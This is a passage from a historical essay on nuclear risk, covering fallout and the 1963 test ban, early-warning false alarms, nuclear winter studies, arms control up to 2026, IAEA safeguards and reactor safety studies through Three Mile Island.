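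A Japanese fishing boat, the *Fukuryu Maru*, was 14 miles outside the official danger area. The Navy had drawn that area to keep out spies, not to protect health. The boat's crew of 23 received about 290 roentgens of radiation, while the limit for Atomic Energy Commission staff was 3.9. One of the crew died that September, possibly in part because of the exposure.

### From fallout to the test ban

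Bravo became an international scandal when the *Fukuryu Maru* reached port two weeks later. In April 1954 the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing, and representatives of the Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations to end tests in their islands. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected a moratorium that month because they thought the United States was ahead in weapons technology and the Soviet Union could catch up by cheating.

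Scientists broadened the case against testing by showing that fallout reached people everywhere. Strontium-90 in the fallout behaves chemically like calcium, so it passes from grass into cows' milk and then into children's bones. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Volunteers in St. Louis began collecting children's milk teeth the same year, and the first results, in 1961, showed that strontium-90 levels had risen through the 1950s.

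The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated a ban. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the others followed. The talks had stalled over underground explosions, which seismologists could not always distinguish from earthquakes. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviets suspected the inspectors of being spies. By early 1963 the Americans were asking for seven inspections a year and the Soviets were offering three. In August 1962 the Americans and British had also proposed a narrower treaty that allowed underground tests and needed no inspectors, but the Soviets rejected it.

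Two months later the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, and for thirteen days the two governments were close to war. Kennedy later put the odds of war between one in three and even. American officials planning an invasion did not know that Soviet troops on the island already had short-range nuclear weapons. Important messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to encode, send and translate, and Khrushchev broadcast his final reply on the radio to save time.

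The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up a hotline, a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow, less than eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The treaty came about nine months after the crisis but almost nine and a half years after the 1954 Bravo test. The crisis made both leaders more willing to agree, but the treaty resembled the one Moscow had rejected in 1962, and fallout was the reason it had been proposed.

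The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout, although France and China did not sign and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980. It did not limit arsenals, and it permitted underground tests, so weapons development continued. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The number of nuclear warheads worldwide rose from roughly 33,000 in 1963 to about 70,000 in 1986. Reducing fallout, the most visible harm, also removed much of the public pressure for further limits, even though the danger of nuclear war was still growing.

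### False alarms

On the last morning of the Cuban missile crisis, an American radar station mistakenly reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. Its operators were running a test tape that simulated an attack just as a satellite appeared over the horizon. The political scientist Scott Sagan described the incident in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and near misses in the American nuclear forces.

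A similar mistake happened on 9 November 1979 at NORAD, the command in Colorado that watches for missile attacks. Its screens showed a massive Soviet strike, and fighter planes took off. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. Someone had fed a simulated attack into the live warning system. NORAD then built a separate facility for testing software.

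Seven months later, on 3 June 1980, screens at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the bomber force showed a constantly changing number of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. The sensors again showed no attack, and the false warning returned three days later. NORAD constantly tested its communication lines by sending messages in the same format as a real warning, but with the number of missiles set to zero. A faulty 46-cent computer chip was replacing some of the zeros with twos. Engineers replaced the chip, redesigned the test messages so that they no longer looked like warnings, and added automatic error checks.

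Sagan used such cases to compare two theories. High reliability theorists think that organisations can run hazardous technologies very safely if they put safety first, have backup systems and learn from mistakes. According to normal accidents theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed, small failures in complex systems with little slack will sometimes combine in ways nobody foresaw. Sagan thought Perrow's theory fit the evidence better. Staff hid errors to avoid blame, secrecy kept one unit from learning what happened in another, and commanders treated a near miss as proof that the safeguards worked. Safety measures can also create new ways to fail, and all three of these false alarms began with tests or exercises meant to keep the warning system reliable.

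Todd La Porte, a leading high reliability theorist, replied in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that his group had never claimed organisations could eliminate failure, and had studied how some keep it rare. The false alarms offer some support for his side too, because officers caught each one quickly by checking independent sensors, and NORAD removed the specific cause after the last two.

But NORAD's corrections only made a particular false warning less likely. They gave a president no more time to judge the next one, and that time could be only a few minutes if the missiles came from submarines. The absence of an accidental war also does not prove that the risk was low. If the chance of one had been 1% every year since the early 1960s, the chance of getting through 65 years without one would still have been about 50%.

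### Nuclear winter

For decades, governments estimated the effects of nuclear war mainly by counting deaths from blast, heat and fallout. In 1982 two atmospheric chemists, Paul Crutzen and John Birks, pointed out that fires from a nuclear war would also produce an enormous amount of smoke. Richard Turco and four colleagues published the first detailed calculations of the effects on climate in *Science* in December 1983 and called the result "nuclear winter".

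Burning cities would release soot. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but a large enough fire could carry it into the stratosphere, above the rain clouds, where it could stay for years. The soot would spread around the world and absorb sunlight before it reached the ground, cooling the land and reducing rainfall. Crops would then fail even in countries that no bomb had hit.

In Turco's calculations, a war of several thousand megatons reduced daylight to a few percent of normal and cooled land to between −15 and −25 °C. Even a 100-megaton war could have severe effects if the targets were cities. These results came from a one-dimensional model, which treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out winds and the warming effect of the oceans. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported much milder cooling from a three-dimensional model and suggested that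 "nuclear autumn" might be a better name than "nuclear winter". They still thought the damage to harvests could be very serious.

Later models with better oceans and stratospheres brought back the more severe results. Joshua Coupe and colleagues (2019) simulated a war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. Summer temperatures fell below freezing across much of the Northern Hemisphere. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) then estimated how many people would have no food two years after wars of different sizes, if countries stopped trading food:

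| War assumed | Weapons | Soot (million tonnes) | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest case | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, largest case | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 5.3 billion |

These figures depend heavily on the amount of soot, which the climate models take as an input. In 2018 a Los Alamos group led by Jon Reisner simulated the fires themselves for a war like the one in the first row and found that little soot reached the stratosphere and the climate barely changed. Alan Robock, who worked on both of the recent soot studies, objected that the group had modelled a suburb with too little to burn. They disagree about how cities burn under nuclear attack, which has happened only twice, both times in 1945.

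Congress asked for an independent review, and the National Academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* in June 2025. The committee accepted that the mechanism could cause serious harm, but it ran no models of its own and didn't estimate how much cooling a particular war would cause. It found some of the greatest uncertainties in the fires and their emissions, and in how people would respond. It criticised earlier studies for assuming much larger wars than today's arsenals allow, or that countries would fire everything they had. The committee's largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in the last row of the table. It recommended that several research groups run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results.

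The possible severity of a nuclear winter is still disputed more than forty years after scientists described it. When they did, the United States and the Soviet Union already had more than 50,000 warheads in total. The governments that built these arsenals had never considered that a successful attack might starve the attacker's own people, even if the other side did not fire back. The discovery owed a lot to research unrelated to weapons policy, on volcanoes, dust storms on Mars and the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs.

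### The end of New START

The Americans and Soviets first limited their long-range missiles in 1972. The deepest cuts came after relations improved in the late 1980s, and no accident prompted them. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They agreed in 1987 to eliminate a class of missiles, and the START I treaty of 1991 reduced long-range weapons. The world's stockpile has since fallen from about 70,000 warheads to about 12,000. This reduction makes the worst case less bad, but the remaining weapons could still kill hundreds of millions of people directly.

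New START, signed in 2010, was the last of these treaties. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and let each side inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped exchanging the required data. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reported.

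Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Donald Trump did not accept. His administration wanted a treaty that included China and also covered Russia's short-range weapons. In Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), a senior American arms control official calls a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate". Russia answered that a broader treaty should include Britain and France. China refuses limits until the two larger powers make deep cuts. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each, counting retired ones.

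The American concern about China is reasonable, since China's arsenal is growing quickly and could reach about 1,000 warheads by 2030. But rejecting the Russian offer did nothing to limit China, and it gave up a temporary cap on Russia, though one without inspections. In late September the Kremlin was still complaining that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

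Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 for the first leaders' talks on nuclear arms control since the treaty expired. They repeated the 1985 declaration and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* notes that they set no timetable and did not commit to reducing their arsenals. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that Xi also proposed a crisis communication system for the three countries. At the start of December 2026, therefore, no treaty limited American, Russian or Chinese warheads.

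Limits on testing are weaker than they look. The 1963 treaty still bans tests above ground, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which would also ban underground tests, has never entered into force. The United States and China signed but never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In October 2025 Trump ordered the United States to resume nuclear testing, though his energy secretary said days later that the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions. Putin has said Russia will resume testing only if the United States does first. The United States has accused China of testing in secret, which China denies.

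## 1953–2026: International inspection of nuclear material

On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower gave his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations General Assembly. He proposed that the nuclear powers contribute some of their uranium to an international agency, which would distribute it to the rest of the world for medicine, farming and electricity. Secrecy offered little protection by then, because the Soviet Union and Britain both had the bomb. Eisenhower also hoped that contributing uranium to the agency would keep it out of weapons.

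The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which some people now propose as a model for an AI agency, began work in Vienna in 1957. It never became a major uranium bank, but the bargain behind that idea lasted. A country could have reactors, fuel and training if it promised to use them peacefully and accepted inspections. The IAEA inspects plants but does not own them, unlike the authority proposed in the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

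At first the agency inspected only particular reactors and shipments, usually because the supplier insisted. A government could accept inspectors at an imported reactor and build another that they never saw. Ireland proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958. France tested its first bomb in 1960 and China in October 1964, which made a treaty more urgent. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in 1970.

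The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. In return, members get access to civil nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The five need not accept inspection, though all have volunteered some civil plants for it. Any member can leave on three months' notice.

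### Whether civil help spread the bomb

Critics of the bargain say it spread the capacity it was meant to contain. The United States trained thousands of foreign nuclear scientists and engineers, exported research reactors, often with highly enriched fuel, and published much of what it knew about separating plutonium. It also supplied Iran's first reactor, which started up in 1967.

Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist, tested this criticism in *Spreading Temptation* (2009), using civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received more help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to finish one, especially if they later faced a security crisis. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely than others to seek or acquire the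 bomb. He argues that a power programme attracts foreign scrutiny and leaves a country more exposed to sanctions, which offsets the technical head start.

Fuhrmann and Miller measured different things, so both may be right. A research reactor with weak supervision can give a government plutonium and trained staff. A large power industry also makes the government dependent on foreign suppliers. Defenders of Atoms for Peace add that other countries would have sold the technology anyway. France, for example, secretly helped Israel build the reactor at Dimona in the late 1950s. That seems a good defence of sharing technology in return for inspection, but a poor defence of the early deals that required only a promise.

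### How inspectors account for plutonium

Each country declares its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the designs of its plants. Operators record everything that enters or leaves. Inspectors check these records by counting and weighing containers, measuring radiation and sending samples to a laboratory. They put seals on stores that should stay shut and install cameras where somebody might carry material out. If a seal is broken or a camera fails, the inspectors lose what they call continuity of knowledge and must measure the contents again.

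Inspectors also need to know how much missing material matters. The IAEA's unit is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20% or more). Both figures allow for losses in manufacture. Some critics think they are too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

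The basic check is a material balance:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Suppose a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel starts the year with 300 kg, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,950 kg and ends with 340 kg. The balance is 10 kg short, which is more than a significant quantity (8 kg). But if measurements of the plutonium passing through are uncertain by 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A 10 kg shortfall is therefore not evidence of theft, and somebody could take 10 kg from the plant even if its books balanced.

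Ten significant quantities understates the problem. If 80 kg is one standard deviation, inspectors who want no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm must ignore any shortfall below about 130 kg. They would then have a 95% chance of detecting a theft only if it reached about 260 kg, enough for more than thirty bombs by the agency's measure. The example is realistic, because Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and the IAEA expects a 1% measurement error at such plants.

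More frequent balances help because less plutonium passes through in each period:

| Balance drawn up | Plutonium handled (kg) | Uncertainty at 1% (kg) | Loss with a 95% chance of detection (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 8,000 | 80 | 263 |
| Monthly | 667 | 6.7 | 22 |
| Weekly | 154 | 1.5 | 5 |

On these figures a weekly balance would probably catch anyone who took 8 kg at once. In practice the improvement is smaller, because every balance requires a new measurement of the plutonium in tanks and pipes, and the error in that measurement doesn't shrink with the interval. A thief could also take the 8 kg over a year, at about 150 grams a week, which no single weekly balance would reveal. Adding up the 52 balances helps if the errors are random, since they partly cancel and leave a yearly uncertainty of about 11 kg. If one instrument reads 1% too high all year, the errors don't cancel and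 the uncertainty is 80 kg again.

So inspectors also monitor the routes out of the plant with cameras, seals and radiation detectors, which can reveal someone removing material even when the loss is too small to show in the accounts. Gauges in the tanks let inspectors track the liquid without stopping the plant.

Accounting can take months to reveal even a large loss. In 2005 operators at THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England, found that a broken pipe had been leaking for months. Liquid containing about 160 kg of plutonium, or twenty significant quantities, had collected on the floor of a sealed cell. The plutonium never left the building, but until then the operators had not known where it was.

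### India's test and the export rules

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s, with heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the contract provided for no inspection, and India described the test as a "peaceful nuclear explosion". It had not joined the NPT and so had not broken it. (The treaty itself looked forward to peaceful explosions, for digging canals and the like.)

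India's test exposed a weakness in the nuclear trade. A strict seller could lose a reactor contract to a lax one. Since 1971, some members of the NPT had been drafting a common list of exports that should require inspection, but France, a major exporter, had not signed the treaty. Seven supplier countries, including France and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and published their guidelines in January 1978, three years and eight months after the test.

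Under the guidelines, buyers had to accept IAEA inspection of listed items, guard them properly and promise not to use them in any nuclear explosive, whatever they called the device. That closed the gap India had used. The suppliers also agreed to be cautious about selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. But the guidelines are not a treaty, and each government decides on its own exports. The original list also left out much ordinary industrial equipment. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, equipped Pakistan's enrichment plant largely by buying components from European firms. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

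The suppliers did not add a list of dual-use equipment until 1992. That year they also agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that accepted inspection of all their nuclear material. In 2008 they exempted India from this condition, at the urging of the United States.

### Iraq's hidden programme and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969. IAEA inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and found the declared material in order. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors far greater powers to search the country. In June, acting on intelligence that included a defector's account, they followed a convoy of trucks and photographed large pieces of enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted in July that it had been running a secret enrichment programme.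 Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter.

Inspectors had verified the material Iraq declared, as the system was designed to do, but had hardly checked whether the declaration was complete. The declared material was also less secure than it looked. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to make a bomb from the highly enriched fuel of its inspected reactors. It planned to finish between inspectors' visits, but the war interrupted the work.

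The IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997, nearly six years after Iraq's admission. A country that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research, manufacture of centrifuge parts and relevant exports. Inspectors can visit undeclared locations, usually at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. In 1992, the agency had already used laboratory analysis to find that samples from North Korea did not match that country's account of the plutonium it had separated.

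The protocol made it much harder to hide a second programme alongside a declared one, but countries, including some that most need watching, can refuse it and keep the older, weaker form of inspection. More than 140 countries have brought it into force. Iran signed it in 2003, applied it for two periods without ratifying it, and stopped for the second time in 2021.

### Nine nuclear-armed states

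In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared that a president in the 1970s might face a world with "15 or 20 or 25" nuclear-armed nations. Four countries had nuclear weapons at the time. The number is now nine, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026): the five that the NPT recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991.

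The treaty was not the only reason for the difference. Kennedy was warning of what might happen if governments failed to act, and American estimates at the time were based largely on which countries could build a bomb. Many of those countries had other reasons not to build one. West Germany and Japan had American protection. In 1976, South Korea gave up a plan to buy a French reprocessing plant after Washington threatened their alliance. Sweden studied the bomb seriously for years and abandoned the idea in the 1960s, partly because of the cost. Argentina and Brazil ended their nuclear rivalry and agreed to inspect each other in 1991, years before either joined the NPT.

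Selection is also a problem, because countries that don't want nuclear weapons are the most likely to sign a treaty against them. Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) by estimating how likely each country was to join. They still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. No statistical correction can fully account for what governments privately intended, but the result suggests that selection alone doesn't explain the difference between members and non-members.

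The treaty probably had most of its effect in combination with the other causes. A government is more willing to do without the bomb if it has evidence that its neighbours are doing without it too, and inspection provides some. Rosner finds it remarkable how few major violations there have been, given how weak enforcement is. North Korea is the clearest example of that weakness. It joined the treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006, and has kept its weapons despite years of sanctions.

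Safeguards are meant to reduce the chance that more governments will get the bomb, which would create more pairs of enemies who could start a nuclear war. They do not limit the largest nuclear danger, which is the arsenals of countries that already have the bomb.

### The failed review of 2026

Members of the NPT normally review it every five years and try to adopt a final document by consensus. The latest conference, which ended in New York on 22 May 2026, was the third in a row to fail to do so. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to language about the Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupies at Zaporizhzhia, according to Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

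This time the main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". American delegates insisted on keeping it, and Iran refused to accept it. Iran also objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear plants. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward. Flatoff and Kimball also report that the five recognised nuclear powers, who agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific commitments on their own weapons.

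The American representative said that the conference may have ended the review process's relevance. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, responded to such pessimism by saying that the treaty's legal obligations remain. She is right that the failure took away none of the inspectors' powers. It did deny the other members a modest gain, since the draft would have set up structured discussions of the nuclear powers' own reports at the next conference, in 2031. The greater danger is that countries without the bomb will gradually stop believing in the bargain behind the treaty, which now has 191 member states.

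### Inspection in Iran

Under a 2015 agreement, Iran limited its uranium enrichment to 3.67% and accepted unusually close inspection. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations by failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June.

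Before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. That contains roughly 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten to eleven significant quantities, which is why The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* describes it as enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The IAEA believes more than 200 kg of the enriched uranium is still at one site, but it has not been able to check.

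The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of June 2025 for their safety, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. A deal reached in Cairo that September set out how inspections would resume. According to the agency's chronology in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), Iran declared the deal void on 20 November, the day the agency's board passed another resolution against the country. The IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors had by then returned to many of the undamaged sites. They had not seen the bombed ones.

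A second war began on 28 February 2026. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending it, and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Inspections did not resume at the bombed sites. On 9 September the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. When it last did so, in 2006, the council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and later imposed sanctions. According to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), council action is unlikely now because Russia and China, which both voted against the resolution, can veto it, a difficulty Baruch had foreseen in 1946.

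Inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the following months. In a report of 13 November, the IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency has not said that Iran is building a bomb. It is also worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran mentioned shortly before the first war. Inspectors have never visited the plant and do not know exactly where it is, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*.

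At a board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle prevented access (Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026)). Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, replied ten days later that the agency cannot demand inspections of sites under threat while refusing to condemn the strikes on them (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)). Grossi, however, has repeatedly said that nobody should attack nuclear facilities. Iran is still legally bound to let the inspectors in. But its fear resembles the Soviet Union's in 1946, because the United States and Israel could use an accurate account of where the surviving uranium is to decide where to bomb.

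## 1957–2026: Reactor safety, from calculated accidents to real ones

The IAEA's inspectors check that civil reactors don't supply weapons programmes, while national regulators are responsible for preventing accidents. US regulators wrote their first safety rules before any commercial reactor had a serious accident. In 1954, Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which already made the country's nuclear weapons, the jobs of promoting the new industry and protecting the public from it.

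### Rules written in advance

Congress wanted to know how bad a reactor accident could be. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory gave an estimate in the AEC's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740. Its analysts assumed that a reactor much smaller than today's lost its cooling water, and that the emergency cooling and the containment building around the reactor both failed. They estimated that such an accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*.

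Brookhaven had no way to calculate how likely such an accident was. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the AEC polled experts, who guessed about one in a million per reactor per year. The AEC admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude" of the figure.

Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. General Electric told Congress that it would stop work on a plant in Illinois unless the government covered more. The Price–Anderson Act of August 1957 added $500 million of government cover and capped the total at $560 million, about 8% of the damage estimated in WASH-740. Walker and Wellock, who were both historians at the American nuclear regulator, say in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010) that Senator Clinton Anderson picked the $500 million "rather arbitrarily". They judge that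 the act's main purpose was to get plants built.

The act also contained some safety reforms, prompted by a dispute over one reactor. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an advanced "fast breeder" within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts reported that it had too little information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. The AEC's chairman had already accepted an invitation to the groundbreaking ceremony. His commission approved construction by three votes to one and refused to give the governor of Michigan the panel's report. In response, Anderson added provisions that established the panel in law, made its advice public and required a hearing on every reactor. The Detroit reactor opened anyway, and in 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, though no one was harmed.

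The AEC relied on several layers of defence: distance from cities, emergency systems to flood or spray an overheating core, and finally the containment building. Engineers were confident that a small reactor's containment would hold even if everything inside it melted.

That confidence didn't last through the boom in reactor orders of the late 1960s. Utilities ordered reactors of up to 1,100 megawatts when nobody had operated one much above 200, and they wanted to build closer to towns. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its caseload grew by about 600%. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that the melted core of a large reactor might break through the containment. Safety therefore depended on the emergency cooling, which nobody had tested at full scale.

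In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long. About 90% of the emergency water ran out through the same break that had drained the model, and none of it reached the core. The model differed a lot from a real reactor, so the result was only a warning. The AEC tried to keep the result quiet, even from the congressional committee that supervised the agency, and rushed out interim rules in June 1971. The hearings on those rules lasted 135 days and exposed disagreements among the AEC's own experts. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, says the AEC had also suppressed a 1965 update of WASH-740, which estimated up to 45,000 deaths from an accident at a larger reactor.

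Congress split the agency in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety in January 1975, and another body took over promotion. Separating the two jobs had taken twenty years, and no accident had forced the change. Critics had pointed out the conflict of interest from the start, but President Nixon asked for a new agency mainly because he hoped it would license plants faster after the Arab oil embargo.

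### Calculating the chance of a meltdown

The AEC had meanwhile commissioned a proper estimate of accident risk. Its analysts used event trees, which start from one failure and trace everything that could happen next. In a small example with invented numbers, a large cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Either of the plant's two emergency pumps can cool the core alone. Each fails to start one time in 100, so if their failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. When a core melts, the containment fails one time in ten.

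| After the pipe breaks | Containment | Result | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one pump works | Not needed | Core survives | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Both pumps fail | Holds | Core melts, little escapes | 9 in 100 million |
| Both pumps fail | Gives way | Core melts, large release | 1 in 100 million |

Analysts calculate the chance that a pump fails using a second diagram, a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure to its possible causes, such as a jammed valve or a maintenance mistake. They can estimate the probability of each cause from ordinary industrial experience, which lets them calculate the probability of an accident that has never happened. Others later tried the method on pathogen laboratories.

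The weak point is the assumption that the failures are independent. Suppose that one time in 1,000 a fire, a flood or a power cut disables both pumps together. The chance of a meltdown then rises elevenfold, to about one in 900,000 a year. If the same event also defeats the containment, the chance of a large release rises a hundredfold, to one in a million. A third pump would hardly help, because the same event would probably disable it too.

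Engineers call this a common-cause failure. One occurred at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975, when a technician searching for air leaks with a candle set fire to electrical cable insulation. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment, backups included.

The NRC published its *Reactor Safety Study* in October 1975. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, had directed some 60 people for three years. His team estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, or a one in 200 chance each year of a melt among the 100 reactors they expected to be running in America by about 1980. They thought most meltdowns would kill nobody. For all 100 reactors together, they put the chance of an accident that quickly killed 1,000 people at one in a million a year, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many.

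The comparison with meteorites annoyed many people, and the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, liked the method and wanted the NRC to use it more, but they couldn't tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low and were certain that the stated uncertainty was too small. Rasmussen's team had handled common-cause failures badly, and its reasons for dismissing fires and earthquakes did not convince the reviewers. The team had also given operators no credit for improvising, which was how the staff at Browns Ferry had saved their reactor. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary.

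Defenders of the study thought its estimate was cautious. The *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which compared Lewis's findings with those of the electricity industry's research institute, concluded that the results could be too optimistic by a factor of four at most and were probably quite pessimistic.

### Five meltdowns in 20,000 reactor-years

Five large power reactors have since melted down: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. The world's power reactors have now run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, or five times the rate Rasmussen's team estimated.

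Whether the study was wrong by a factor of five depends heavily on what one counts. The last column below shows how likely it would be to see at least as many events as were counted if the true rate were one in 20,000.

| What is counted | Observed rate | Probability if the 1975 estimate were right |
|---|---|---|
| Five melted reactors, worldwide | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4%, if each had melted independently |
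| Three accidents, worldwide | 1 in 7,000 | 8% |
| One accident, United States only | About 1 in 5,000 | About 20% |

The American row is the fairest test of the estimate, because the study covered only the water-cooled designs then in use in the United States. The single accident in that row is compatible with the estimate. Chernobyl had an entirely different design. The Fukushima reactors were similar to American ones, but one tsunami disabled all three, so they count as one piece of evidence. The count also leaves out smaller partial meltdowns, such as the one near Detroit, and plants have changed after every accident, so the past rate is a poor guide to the future.

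Still, the three Fukushima meltdowns reveal a gap in the calculation. A risk figure for one reactor is a poor measure of the risk at a site where the same tsunami can hit six.

### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. The emergency cooling came on automatically, but the operators believed that the reactor had too much water. They cut the flow to a trickle, and about half the core melted.

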